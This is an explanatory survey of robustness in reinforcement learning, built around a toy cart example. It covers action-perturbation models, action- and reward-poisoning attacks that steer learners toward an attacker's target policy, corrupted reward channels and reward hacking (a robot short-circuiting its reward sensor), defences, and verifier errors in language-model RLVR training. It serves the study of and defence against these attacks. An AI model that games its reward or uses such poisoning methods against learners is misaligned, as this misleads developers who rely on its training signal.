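Suppose the cart's sensor works perfectly, but its motor does the opposite of each command with probability q. A flipped command costs as much as a false reading, so the policy of going when the way is clear and waiting when it is blocked again averages 0.5 − 2.5q. At an error rate of 0.3, either fault lowers the average from 0.5 to −0.25. The faults differ in what the cart can do about them:

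| Policy | Average, sensor wrong 30% of the time | Average, motor wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Go when the sensor reads clear, otherwise wait | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Always wait | 0 | −0.45 |
| Always go | −1.5 | −1.05 |
| Wait when the sensor reads clear, otherwise go | −1.25 | −1.25 |

The cart can protect itself from a bad sensor by ignoring the readings and waiting, but waiting doesn't protect it from a bad motor, because "wait" is also a command and the motor turns it into "go" three times in ten. No policy earns more than −0.25. The original policy remains the best one for every q below 0.5, so knowing the error rate or training further would not help. The motor has to be repaired, or the cart needs a brake that works without it. Measuring only the fall from 0.5 to −0.25 would not show which remedy the cart needs.

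### Two action-robust models

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two models of an adversary that perturbs actions. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP, or PR-MDP, the adversary sometimes replaces the agent's action. If the agent's policy is π and the adversary's is π̄, the probability that the environment executes action a in state s is

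(1 − α) · π(a | s) + α · π̄(a | s)

The noisy action-robust MDP, or NR-MDP, is for continuous actions, such as the force on a joint. The adversary adds to the agent's action at every step, and the environment executes a weighted average of the agent's action a and the adversary's action ā:

ã = (1 − α) · a + α · ā

In both models, the agent seeks the policy with the highest value under the worst-case adversary. With α = 0.1, the PR-MDP adversary chooses the action at one step in ten on average, while the NR-MDP adversary's action is mixed with the agent's at every step, with a weight of 0.1. Tessler and colleagues compare the first to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a heavier robot.

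In a PR-MDP, the designer chooses only the number α, whereas a classical robust MDP requires the designer to specify a set of possible transition functions. The PR-MDP is a robust MDP in which α determines that set, so the set may not contain the disturbance the designer is worried about. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) keeps the same model but lets the adversary take control with any probability up to a limit ρ.

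In a single-step problem such as the junction, a PR-MDP adversary never changes the best policy. The agent cannot influence what happens when the adversary acts, so it should choose the action that is best when it acts itself. Over many steps the best policy can change, because the agent's position affects how much harm the adversary can do by replacing a later action. For example, a robot that people may push should keep further from the stairs.

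Tessler and colleagues prove that a PR-MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but that an NR-MDP may not. For example, suppose a car in an NR-MDP has to swerve left or right around an obstacle. Steering runs from −1, full left, to 1, full right, the reward is the size of the executed swerve, and α is 0.5. If the car always steers the same way, the adversary can steer equally far the other way, making the reward 0. If the car steers fully left or fully right at random, with equal probability, the adversary has to act without knowing which, and the average reward is 0.5 whatever the adversary does.

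Tessler and colleagues adapted DDPG, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy for continuous actions, and trained a second network as the adversary. They chose the settings on Hopper and used them on other MuJoCo tasks. In most tasks, both kinds of robust agent did better than ordinary DDPG when the robot's mass changed or random actions replaced some of the agent's own. But on InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, the PR-MDP version did worse. The researchers suggest that an adversary that is too strong keeps the agent from solving this task.

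The robust agents also did better in most tasks when nothing disturbed them. No policy can beat an optimal one in the undisturbed environment, so the ordinary agents cannot have learned optimal policies in those tasks. The adversary may have helped partly by making the agents explore more. On Hopper, the PR-MDP adversary varied the actions so much that the agent outperformed ordinary DDPG without the random noise that DDPG needs to explore. But exploration does not explain everything, because with the NR-MDP most of the gain remained when the adversary took no part in collecting the data.

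The gain also depends on α. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) compared α = 0.01 with α = 0.2 in the NR-MDP. The stronger adversary (α = 0.2) lowered the return on Hopper and HalfCheetah in the training environment, but in most tasks it produced policies whose return fell less when the robot's mass changed. The paper's own method adjusts α during training, using the distance between the agent's action and the adversary's.

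### Spreading an attack over time

An attacker with a limited budget has to decide when to use it. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) compared two white-box attacks. The myopic attack uses gradients to find the change to each action, of size at most b, that most lowers the agent's estimate of the action's value. For PPO, which does not estimate action values, it uses the probability that the policy gives to the action instead.

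The look-ahead attack has a total budget B for the next H steps, and works as follows:

1. It runs a copy of the agent in a copy of the environment for H steps.
2. At each simulated step, it calculates a perturbation with no limit on its size.
3. It shrinks the sizes of these perturbations until together they fit the budget, which sets a separate limit for each step.
4. It fits each perturbation to its step's limit, which also divides the change among the dimensions of the action, such as the engines of a spacecraft.
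5. It applies only the first perturbation to the real agent, subtracts its size from the budget, and plans again for the remaining steps.

The simulated agent takes its normal actions throughout. The attack can therefore find the moments when the agent is most sensitive, but it does not plan perturbations that build on each other, as a learned adversary can.

Lee and colleagues tested both attacks on a PPO agent in LunarLander, setting the myopic attack's per-step budget to b = B/H so that both attacks had the same total budget. With a budget of 3 over five steps, only the look-ahead attack succeeded, so testing with the myopic attack alone would have made a vulnerable agent look robust. With a budget of 5, the myopic attack also had a visible effect, but the look-ahead attack did much more damage.

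The look-ahead attack can also show which actuator matters most. In one episode, it stopped disturbing the sideways engines after 270 steps and concentrated on the main engine. The spacecraft, which had already landed, took off again and hovered, using up fuel.

These perturbations are large, because the main engine's control runs from −1 to 1 and any value of 0 or below turns the engine off, so a change of 1 can take it from full power to off. The look-ahead attack also requires the agent's weights and a simulator in the same state as the real environment, which few attackers of a physical machine would have.

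Tan and colleagues trained PPO agents on LunarLander while the myopic attack perturbed every action with a budget of 1 per step. An L₁ budget concentrates the attack on one engine, while an L₂ budget spreads it over both. On their scale, a score below 1 means the spacecraft crashed or flew out of the frame, and a score above 2.5 means it landed and turned off its engines.

| Attack | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, attacked | Robust agent, no attack | Robust agent, attacked |
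|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 2.21 | 0.74 | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| L₂ | 2.21 | 0.60 | 1.74 | 2.00 |

Both robust agents scored higher under attack than without it. They had trained only under attack, so they may have come to rely on it. But the differences are smaller than the spread of the scores and may be due to chance. Tan and colleagues tested each agent only against the kind of attack it had trained on, so the results do not show how it would do against the look-ahead attack.

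### Learning from an action that never happened

Replacing an agent's action during training also corrupts the data. The learner records the action it chose, but the reward and next state come from the action the environment executed, so the learner attributes the outcome to the wrong action.

Suppose the cart learns with a motor that flips 30 per cent of its commands. It learns that "go" is worth 0.7 and "wait" 0.3 at a clear junction, and that "go" is worth −2.8 and "wait" −1.2 at a blocked one. All four values are wrong for a working motor, but the better action still ranks first at each junction, so the cart learns the right policy and earns 0.5 once somebody repairs the motor. If the motor flips more than half the commands, the rankings reverse, and the cart learns to wait when the way is clear and go when it is blocked. That is the best policy for this motor, but it earns −2 after a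 repair.

An engineer could instead measure what the motor does and record the executed action. DQN can learn from these records because it can use actions that its own policy did not choose. The cart would then learn the correct values for a working motor. This method is better if the fault will be gone in deployment, but if the fault will remain, the cart needs to learn the results of its commands.

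### Steering a learner by changing only its actions

An attacker positioned between the agent and the environment can replace the agent's actions so that the agent adopts the attacker's target policy. Liu and Lai (2021) call this action poisoning in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker leaves the observations and rewards unchanged. Liu and Lai measure the attack's cost, which is the number of actions the attacker changes, and its loss, which is the number of steps on which the agent departs from the target policy.

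If the attacker knows the environment, it can simply replace any action other than the target action with the one that leads to the worst result. Suppose the cart can also reverse, at a reward of −1, and the attacker wants it to wait every time. Whenever the cart chooses to go at a clear junction, the attacker makes it reverse. Choosing to go then earns −1 and waiting earns 0, so the cart learns to wait, and after that the attacker rarely has to intervene.

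A short argument limits how often the attacker must act. A learner's regret is the total reward it loses during training compared with the best policy. In the environment as it appears to the learner, the target policy is the best one, and every departure from it costs at least some amount Δ. The number of departures therefore satisfies

expected cost ≤ expected loss ≤ regret / Δ

With the reversing cart, Δ is 1, so a learner whose regret is 100 departs from the target at most 100 times on average. An efficient learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the share of actions that the attacker has to change shrinks towards zero.

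The method fails if the target action is the worst one available, because the attacker then has nothing worse to substitute. For example, if an agent at a clear junction can only "go" or "wait", the attacker cannot make waiting look better than going. Liu and Lai therefore assume that the target policy never requires the worst action.

They also considered an "exchange" attack, which swaps the best action with the target action in both directions. They rejected it because the attacker would have to intervene throughout training and the agent's reward would not fall. The second reason holds only while the swapping continues. At the junction, this attack could teach the cart to command "wait" when the way is clear and "go" when it is blocked, while the motor does the opposite and the cart earns its usual 0.5. If a developer then froze the policy and deployed it without the attacker, it would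 average −2, the worst possible, and the developer could not have predicted this from the training rewards.

An attacker that does not know the environment has to find out which action is worst, and Liu and Lai's LCB-H attack does this while the learner trains. When the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker usually substitutes the target action, which helps it estimate the target policy's value. With probability 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode, it instead substitutes the action that could be the worst, given its estimates so far and their uncertainty. The learner still gains nothing by departing from the target policy, because the outcome is a mixture of the target action's result and something worse.

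Liu and Lai prove that the number of actions this attack changes also grows more slowly than the number of steps. Against UCB-H, an efficient form of Q-learning, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. They confirmed the logarithmic growth against three learning algorithms in a simulated world with ten states and five actions, across a billion episodes of ten steps each. The general bound has such large constants that it exceeds the total number of steps in this simulation, so the evidence that the attack changed few actions there comes from the measurements.

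The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the environment, but it must see every state, action and reward and be able to replace any action. The proofs cover only problems small enough to store in a table. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by replacing actions, as in the Daze attack.

### Changing the action or changing the record

An attacker with access to the stored data could alter the recorded actions and leave the motor alone. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, argue that the two attacks are equivalent, and they show it for a single step:

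- *Altered record.* The cart chooses "go" at a clear junction, goes, and earns 1. The attacker changes the stored action to "wait".
- *Altered execution.* The cart chooses "wait" at a clear junction. The attacker makes it go, and it earns 1. The learner stores "wait", because that is what it chose.

An attacker on the motor and an attacker on the data can both produce a record in which waiting at a clear junction earns 1, so the learner draws the same conclusion from either attack. The argument requires a policy that gives every action some probability, because the attacker on the motor can create this record only when the cart chooses "wait". If the cart chooses it at one in a hundred clear junctions, that attacker can create the record only at that one, while an attacker on the data could also alter the records from the other ninety-nine.

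The equivalence also applies only to learning. Altered records cannot affect a frozen policy, but altered execution can still drive the agent into a blocked junction. A learner that keeps its own log of commands can easily spot an altered record, as Sun and colleagues note, but detecting an altered execution requires measuring what the motor did.

Their experiments suggest that poisoned actions can also steer neural networks, which Liu and Lai's proofs do not cover. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and on LunarLander, their attack made policy-based learners adopt the policy of always going right, whether they altered the states, the actions or the rewards.

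### Action disturbances compared with others

Glossop and colleagues trained four agents to balance a pole on a cart, two with the ordinary algorithms PPO and SAC and two with algorithms designed for robustness. To compare disturbances at different points of the control loop, they then added disturbances of five shapes to the observations, the actions or the dynamics. They disturbed the dynamics by applying a force to the top of the pole.

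The main finding is that the agents coped better with disturbed actions than with disturbed observations or dynamics. PPO, for example, balanced the pole almost perfectly under a constant extra force of up to 5 newtons on the cart, while a sawtooth wave in the observations quickly reduced every agent's score to zero. The algorithms designed for robustness did not do consistently better than the ordinary ones.

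There were exceptions. White noise did little harm in either the observations or the actions. A two-step impulse in the observations hardly affected any agent, even at very high values, but an impulse in the actions could make the pole fall.

The comparison also lacks a common scale. Glossop and colleagues measured action disturbances in newtons and observation disturbances in metres, radians and their rates of change. A force of 5 newtons is neither larger nor smaller than an angle of a tenth of a radian, so the ranking depends partly on the ranges they chose.

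Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) tested five algorithms on five MuJoCo tasks in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*. They expressed many of their perturbations as a percentage of the action or observation, which brought the two closer to a common scale. Up to about 50 per cent, simple perturbations did as much harm to observations as to actions, and more on Hopper, Swimmer and Walker. Above that, the harm from perturbing observations levelled off, while the harm from perturbing actions kept growing. Glossop's ranking therefore seems to hold for small perturbations and reverse for large ones.

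A likely explanation is that a false observation can at most make the policy choose its worst action, after which a larger error does no further harm. An extra force on the cart has no such limit and can exceed any force the policy would command. This would also explain why a brief impulse did more harm when added to the actions than to the observations.

Robustness also depends on the type of attack. SAC was one of the two algorithms most robust to the simple perturbations, but it lost much of its reward when Liu and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' myopic attack, even at a small budget. The other four algorithms were not as sensitive to this attack, and Liu and colleagues could not explain why SAC was.

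## Perturbing the reward the agent learns from

A cart with perfect sensors and motors will still drive into blocked junctions if it was trained with false rewards for doing so. An ordinary policy doesn't use the reward once it is frozen, so false rewards can damage it only during training. The damage stays in its weights even after an engineer repairs the reward channel.

### A false reward at the junction

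Suppose a fault in the cart's scoring program affects only one outcome. When the cart goes at a blocked junction, the program reports +1 in 90 per cent of cases and the true −4 in the rest. The average reported reward for going is then

0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−4) = 0.5

Waiting earns 0, so the learner concludes that going is better at blocked junctions too.

| Policy | Average reported reward | Average true reward |
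|---|---|---|
| Always go | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| Go when clear, wait when blocked | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait when clear, go when blocked | 0.25 | −2 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0 |

The learner therefore always goes. A developer monitoring the reported reward sees 0.75, which is more than the best policy can actually earn, so the fault looks like unusually successful training.

The harm from false rewards depends on whether they reverse the ranking of two actions, so it does not grow steadily with the error rate. If the program misreports a fraction f of these collisions, the average reported reward for going is 5f − 4, which is positive only when f exceeds 0.8. A learner with enough data still finds the right policy and earns 0.5 when f is 79 per cent, but always goes and earns −1.5 when f is 81 per cent. Sensor errors, by contrast, reduce the cart's reward a little more with every increase in their rate.

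### The corrupted reward channel

Noise that is zero on average cancels out over many samples, but an error that favours one outcome does not. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models such errors by adding a corruption function C to an ordinary MDP. In a state s with true reward r, the agent observes C(s, r). Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state.

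One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. C returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward, and leaves rewards elsewhere unchanged. Another is a boat-racing agent that scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. Its designers had written a reward that did not measure what they wanted. The model covers this case as well as sensor faults because it compares the observed reward with the intended one.

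Everitt and colleagues first prove an impossibility result about regret, measured in true reward. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption function produces the same observations. For example, suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes a cake:

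| Activity | Observed reward | True reward, honest channel | True reward, mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showering | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Showering is better by 0.4 in one world and baking is better by 0.4 in the other. The robot observes the same rewards in both, so it cannot learn which world it is in, however much experience it gets. If it always picks the same activity, it loses 0.4 per step in one of the two worlds. If it divides its time equally, it loses an average of 0.2 per step in each, and no strategy has a smaller worst-case loss.

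The result depends on allowing every kind of corruption, so Everitt and colleagues next assume that only a few states are corrupt, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Under these assumptions, even an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can suffer nearly the maximum regret with just two corrupt states. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks best, but its observations would be the same if that state were corrupt and had the lowest true reward.

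### Checking a reward from somewhere else

The agents in these proofs learn about a state's reward only while they are in that state. If the sensor fails in the shower, nothing the robot observes in the kitchen can correct the error. Everitt and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable with "decoupled" feedback, where an agent in one state can learn the reward of another, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower.

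Their smallest example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. An ordinary agent observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0 if state 2 is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if state 1 is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the agent observes rewards for both states from each state. If it observes 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2 both times, these must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

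If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe or from at least 2q + 1 different states. In the second case, at most q of the observations are false, so a majority vote gives the true reward.

This works when the corruption depends on where the agent is, as it does in the shower, but not when the judgement itself is faulty. If the cart's scoring program cannot detect a collision, querying it about blocked junctions from a hundred other places will produce the same error each time. The cart would need a different source of evidence, such as a bumper switch or a person, and Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several.

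When the agent has no second source of information about the reward, "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" suggests quantilisation. The agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the agent loses at most about 0.06 reward per step on average.

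One experiment tested quantilising agents on a five-by-five grid with one goal tile worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile, whose observed reward was 1 and true reward 0. Q-learning, which learns action values as DQN does but without a neural network, averaged an observed reward of 0.923 but a true reward of 0.009. The quantilising agents averaged a true reward between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold. With four goal tiles they averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, while Q-learning still averaged 0.009. Quantilising therefore depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones, which a designer may not be able to check.

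### Random errors and the reward confusion matrix

If reward errors are random and occur at known rates, the learner can correct for them without a second source. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) describes the errors with a confusion matrix C. Its entry in row j and column k is the probability that the learner receives reward level k when the true level is j.

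For a reward with two levels, r₊ and r₋, such as a verifier's mark for a right or wrong answer, the matrix contains two error rates. The learner receives r₋ instead of r₊ with probability e₊, and r₊ instead of r₋ with probability e₋. The correction replaces a reported r₊ with a new value v₊ and a reported r₋ with v₋, chosen so that the average equals the true reward in both cases:

(1 − e₊) · v₊ + e₊ · v₋ = r₊

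e₋ · v₊ + (1 − e₋) · v₋ = r₋

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − e₋ and the lower by e₊, then subtracting, eliminates v₋. Eliminating v₊ works the same way, and the solution is

v₊ = [ (1 − e₋) · r₊ − e₊ · r₋ ] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

v₋ = [ (1 − e₊) · r₋ − e₋ · r₊ ] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

To check that the correction is unbiased, suppose the true reward is r₊. The average corrected reward is (1 − e₊) · v₊ + e₊ · v₋. When we substitute the two solutions, the terms in r₋ cancel, leaving

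[ (1 − e₊)(1 − e₋) − e₊e₋ ] · r₊ / (1 − e₊ − e₋) = r₊

because the bracket equals 1 − e₊ − e₋. The same substitution gives r₋ when the true reward is r₋. With more than two levels, the corrected values are C⁻¹ times the list of true levels, provided that C has an inverse. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning on the corrected rewards still converges to the optimal action values.

At the junction, r₊ is 1 and r₋ is −4. The program never misreports a clear junction, so e₊ is 0. It misreports a blocked one with probability 0.9, so e₋ is 0.9. The formulas give v₊ = 1 and v₋ = −49, so the learner keeps every reported +1 and counts each reported −4 as −49. The average reward for going at a blocked junction is then 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−49) = −4, and the cart learns to wait.

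The correction makes the rewards much more variable. The corrected reward for a collision has a standard deviation of 15, and after ten collisions there is still a 35 per cent chance that the learner has never received a −4. Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples grows with 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)², which is 100 here. If e₊ + e₋ equals 1, the formula divides by zero, because each report is then equally likely whatever the true reward is, so the reports contain no information about it.

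In CartPole, the reward is +1 for every step the pole stays up. When the researchers changed 70 per cent of these rewards to −1, the average reward the learner received was −0.4 per step, so it got a higher total by letting the pole fall quickly. DQN scored 17.2 out of 200. With the correction, using the known error rates, it scored 185.8.

Developers seldom know the error rates. Wang and colleagues estimate them by collecting repeated reports for the same state and action, and treating the most common report as the true reward. Using these estimates, PPO improved by an average of 84.6 per cent on five Atari games at an error rate of 10 per cent, and by 80.8 per cent at 30 per cent, though its score on Seaquest fell from 409 to 262 at the higher rate. The estimate would fail completely at the junction, where nine in ten reports of a collision are +1, because the method would take +1 as the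 true reward and treat the correct reports as errors. The method also assumes the same error rates in every state, so it doesn't cover faults like the one in the shower.

### The smallest change that installs a policy

An attacker can choose which rewards to falsify. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker that knows the environment and wants the learner to adopt a target policy π† with as little change to the rewards as possible. The attacker replaces the true reward function R with the function R̂ that solves

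minimise ‖R̂ − R‖₂, subject to score(π†) ≥ score(π) + ε for every other deterministic policy π

A policy's score is its discounted return under the poisoned rewards R̂, multiplied by 1 − γ. At the junction, this equals the average reward. The margin ε ensures that the target policy scores clearly higher than the others.

Suppose the target is to go every time and ε is 0.1. Half the junctions are blocked, so going at a blocked one has to look better than waiting by 0.2. The attacker could raise the reward for going from −4 to 0.2, a change of 4.2. Changing both rewards by 2.1, so that going appears to earn −1.9 and waiting −2.1, gives a smaller total change of √(2.1² + 2.1²), or about 2.97. The rewards at clear junctions can stay as they are.

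### A defence that works backwards

Because an attack of this form changes the rewards as little as possible, it leaves every action whose reward it had to lower exactly ε short of the target policy. A learner that sees such a gap can work out which true rewards the attacker might have started from. At the blocked junction, the possible true rewards are −1.9 − x for going and −2.1 + x for waiting, for any x ≥ 0.

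The defence by Banihashem and colleagues chooses the policy with the best worst-case score over all the candidates. If the cart goes at more than half of the blocked junctions, a large x makes its loss enormous. If it tosses a coin, x cancels out and the average there is −2 in every candidate. Waiting more often would be slightly worse if x were 0. The defended cart therefore goes at clear junctions, tosses a coin at blocked ones, and earns

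½ · 1 + ½ · (−2) = −0.5

That is one point better than the undefended cart's −1.5 and one point worse than the best policy. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, against such an attack, the defended policy's true score is never lower than its score under the poisoned rewards. Both scores are −0.5 here. A developer can therefore calculate a guaranteed minimum for the true score without seeing the true rewards.

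The guarantee holds only for attacks of the assumed form. The faulty scoring program at the start of this example raised the reward for going at a blocked junction to 0.5 and left the reward for waiting at 0. The defence would again toss a coin there. Its score under the reported rewards would be 0.625, but its true average would be −0.5, more than 1 below the supposed minimum.

The learner also has to guess an upper limit for ε. If the guess is too low, the defence returns the attacker's policy unchanged. If it is too high, the defence can treat unaltered rewards as poisoned. With unaltered rewards at the junction and a limit of 0.5 or more, the cart would toss a coin at clear junctions and earn 0.25 instead of 0.5. An attacker that knows the limit can choose an ε above it, but must then change the rewards more.

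The method also needs a finite table of states and actions. In a four-state chain that Banihashem and colleagues use as an example, the defended policy scored 0.03 under the true rewards, compared with 0.34 for the best policy. Adding random noise to the poisoned rewards weakened the defence in their experiments, because the noise hid some of the exact gaps. They also prove that in some environments the defended policy can lose more than the attacker's target policy would.

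### Attackers that know neither the learner nor the environment

Calculating the smallest change requires full knowledge of the environment. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) assume an attacker that sees each state, action and reward as it occurs, but doesn't know the learning algorithm or how the environment works. They limit how many steps it may corrupt, how much it may change any single reward, and how much it may change the rewards in one episode.

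Their simplest attack changes the reward by a fixed amount at random steps. It often achieves little. In a task where every episode has the same length, it shifts the return of all policies equally, so their ranking stays the same. The two stronger attacks start from a policy that the attacker makes up at random:

- *Action evasion* lowers the reward whenever the agent's action is close to the one the random policy would take. The agent learns to avoid those actions, some of which it needed.
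- *Action inducing* lowers the reward whenever the agent's action is far from the random policy's, so the agent learns to imitate a policy that is usually bad.

Like Liu and Lai's attack on actions, both become cheap once the agent has learned to avoid the penalties.

On Hopper, the attacker could lower a reward by 25, when even a very good policy earns only about 4 per step. Training lasted 600,000 steps. Without an attack, SAC scored 3496 and TD3, an improved version of DDPG, scored 3502. The table shows the true return of the best policy that each algorithm found at any point in training, averaged over ten runs:

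| Attack | SAC, 1% of steps | SAC, 2% of steps | TD3, 1% of steps | TD3, 2% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps | 3355 | 3492 | 3482 | 3021 |
| Action evasion | 2220 | 55 | 159 | 23 |
| Action inducing | 2224 | 2901 | 963 | 1501 |

Action evasion on 2 per cent of the steps ruined both agents' performance, while random changes of the same size hardly affected SAC. Other researchers had tested robustness by reversing the sign of every reward. When Xu and colleagues reversed it on only 1 per cent of the steps, this also had little effect, and SAC scored 3521. The stronger attacks also failed in some cases, such as against one version of DQN on LunarLander.

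Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to make the agent learn a policy the attacker has chosen. Their attacker subtracts Δ · d from the reward, where d runs from 0 to 1 and measures the distance between the agent's action and the target action. If, with probability at least 1 − p, the learner's actions are on average within δ of the best ones in the environment it experiences, the total change in reward over T steps is at most (δ + p) · Δ · T. When δ + p = 0.05, this bound is a twentieth of the change from applying the full penalty at every step.

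Penalties are easier to detect than inflated rewards. To make the cart always go, an attacker could subtract 5 from the reward for waiting at a blocked junction. The cart would soon stop waiting and the attacker could stop intervening, but the reported average would then be the true one, −1.5, and a developer would probably notice. The faulty scoring program keeps the reported average at 0.75, but it has to misreport 45 per cent of all trips throughout training. The sabotage of the SAC agent that scored 55 on Hopper is also easy to see. Xu and Singh's attack would be more worrying if its target were a policy that earns nearly as much as the best one but does something unsafe that the reward barely measures.

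### Agents that read rewards after deployment

Some agents with frozen weights still depend on rewards, because they learn "in context". A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, reads a record of its recent observations, actions and rewards to choose the next action, so its behaviour changes as the record grows. If a cart controlled by such an agent received a few false rewards of +1 for collisions after deployment, it could start driving into blocked junctions. Clearing the record would remove the false rewards, whereas a policy that had trained on them would need retraining.

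Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, attacked the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which is trained on many tasks to predict the best action from a record of past interactions. In the simplest test, the agent chose 500 times among five options with unknown average rewards between 0 and 1. The attacker could add a fixed amount to each option's reward, within a budget, and each reward had a 40 per cent chance of being altered in this way.

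The researchers also made a robust version, AT-DPT, by training the agent against attackers that were learning at the same time. They compared both with Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, and with crUCB, which discards the most extreme rewards before estimating an average. The figures are total regret, measured in true reward, so lower is better. Choosing at random would give a total regret of about 167.

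| Agent | No attack | Random attack | Attack trained against this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| crUCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

The trained attack raised DPT's regret fivefold without changing its weights. Adversarial training removed most of that increase but gave no protection against random attacks. AT-DPT had higher regret under a random attack than under the attack trained against it, so the trained attack was not the worst case.

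When Sasnauskas and colleagues used a more capable attacker, a transformer that adapted its false rewards to the agent's past choices, AT-DPT's regret rose to 88. Training against adaptive attackers lowered its regret under this attack to 37 but raised its regret without an attack to 21.

The same pattern appeared in a small grid world with two goals, where higher scores are better. Under attack, DPT's score fell from 307 to 144, while AT-DPT's fell only from 267 to 242. Without an attack, AT-DPT scored 13 per cent lower than DPT. Sasnauskas and colleagues see a similar risk for agents built on language models, because external tools can put false information into the record that the model reads.

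## Faulty rewards in the training of language models

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often use reinforcement learning to train it further on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. The question is the observation, and the whole answer counts as a single action. A verifier, which may be a program or another model, checks the answer against an answer key or a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

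Verifiers make mistakes. A checker that compares text character by character may reject "0.5" when the answer key contains "1/2", and a wrong program may pass if the tests miss the case where it fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones.

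### Comparing answers within a group

Much of this training uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the verifier gives each one a reward. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Finally, it adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

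Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

### How random errors weaken the signal

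Two rates describe a verifier's errors. The false positive rate, ρ⁺, is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, and the false negative rate, ρ⁻, is the probability that it rejects a correct one. (They are the e₋ and e₊ of the reward confusion matrix.) A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With a perfect verifier, J is 1. If the errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is correct, J is also the factor by which they shrink the learning signal. To see why, let c be the share of correct answers. The mean reported reward is ρ⁺ + J · c. Subtracting it from the average reward of each kind of answer gives

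correct: (1 − ρ⁻) − (ρ⁺ + J · c) = J · (1 − c)

wrong: ρ⁺ − (ρ⁺ + J · c) = −J · c

These are the values for a perfect verifier, 1 − c and −c, multiplied by J. For example, if ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, then J = 0.7, and the average reward is 0.9 for correct answers and 0.2 for wrong ones. If a quarter of the answers are correct, the group mean is 0.375, and the differences from it are 0.525 and −0.175, compared with 0.75 and −0.25 without errors. The errors also raise the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.484, so dividing by it shrinks the differences a little further. The gap between correct and wrong answers is then 63 per cent of its size without errors.

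When J is 0, e₊ and e₋ add up to 1 and the rewards contain no information about whether an answer is correct. A verifier that accepts 90 per cent of both correct and wrong answers has a J of 0, although it seems merely lenient. When J is below 0, wrong answers receive higher rewards on average than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a formula for the course of training. If p is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, then in the simplest case p changes at the rate

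dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

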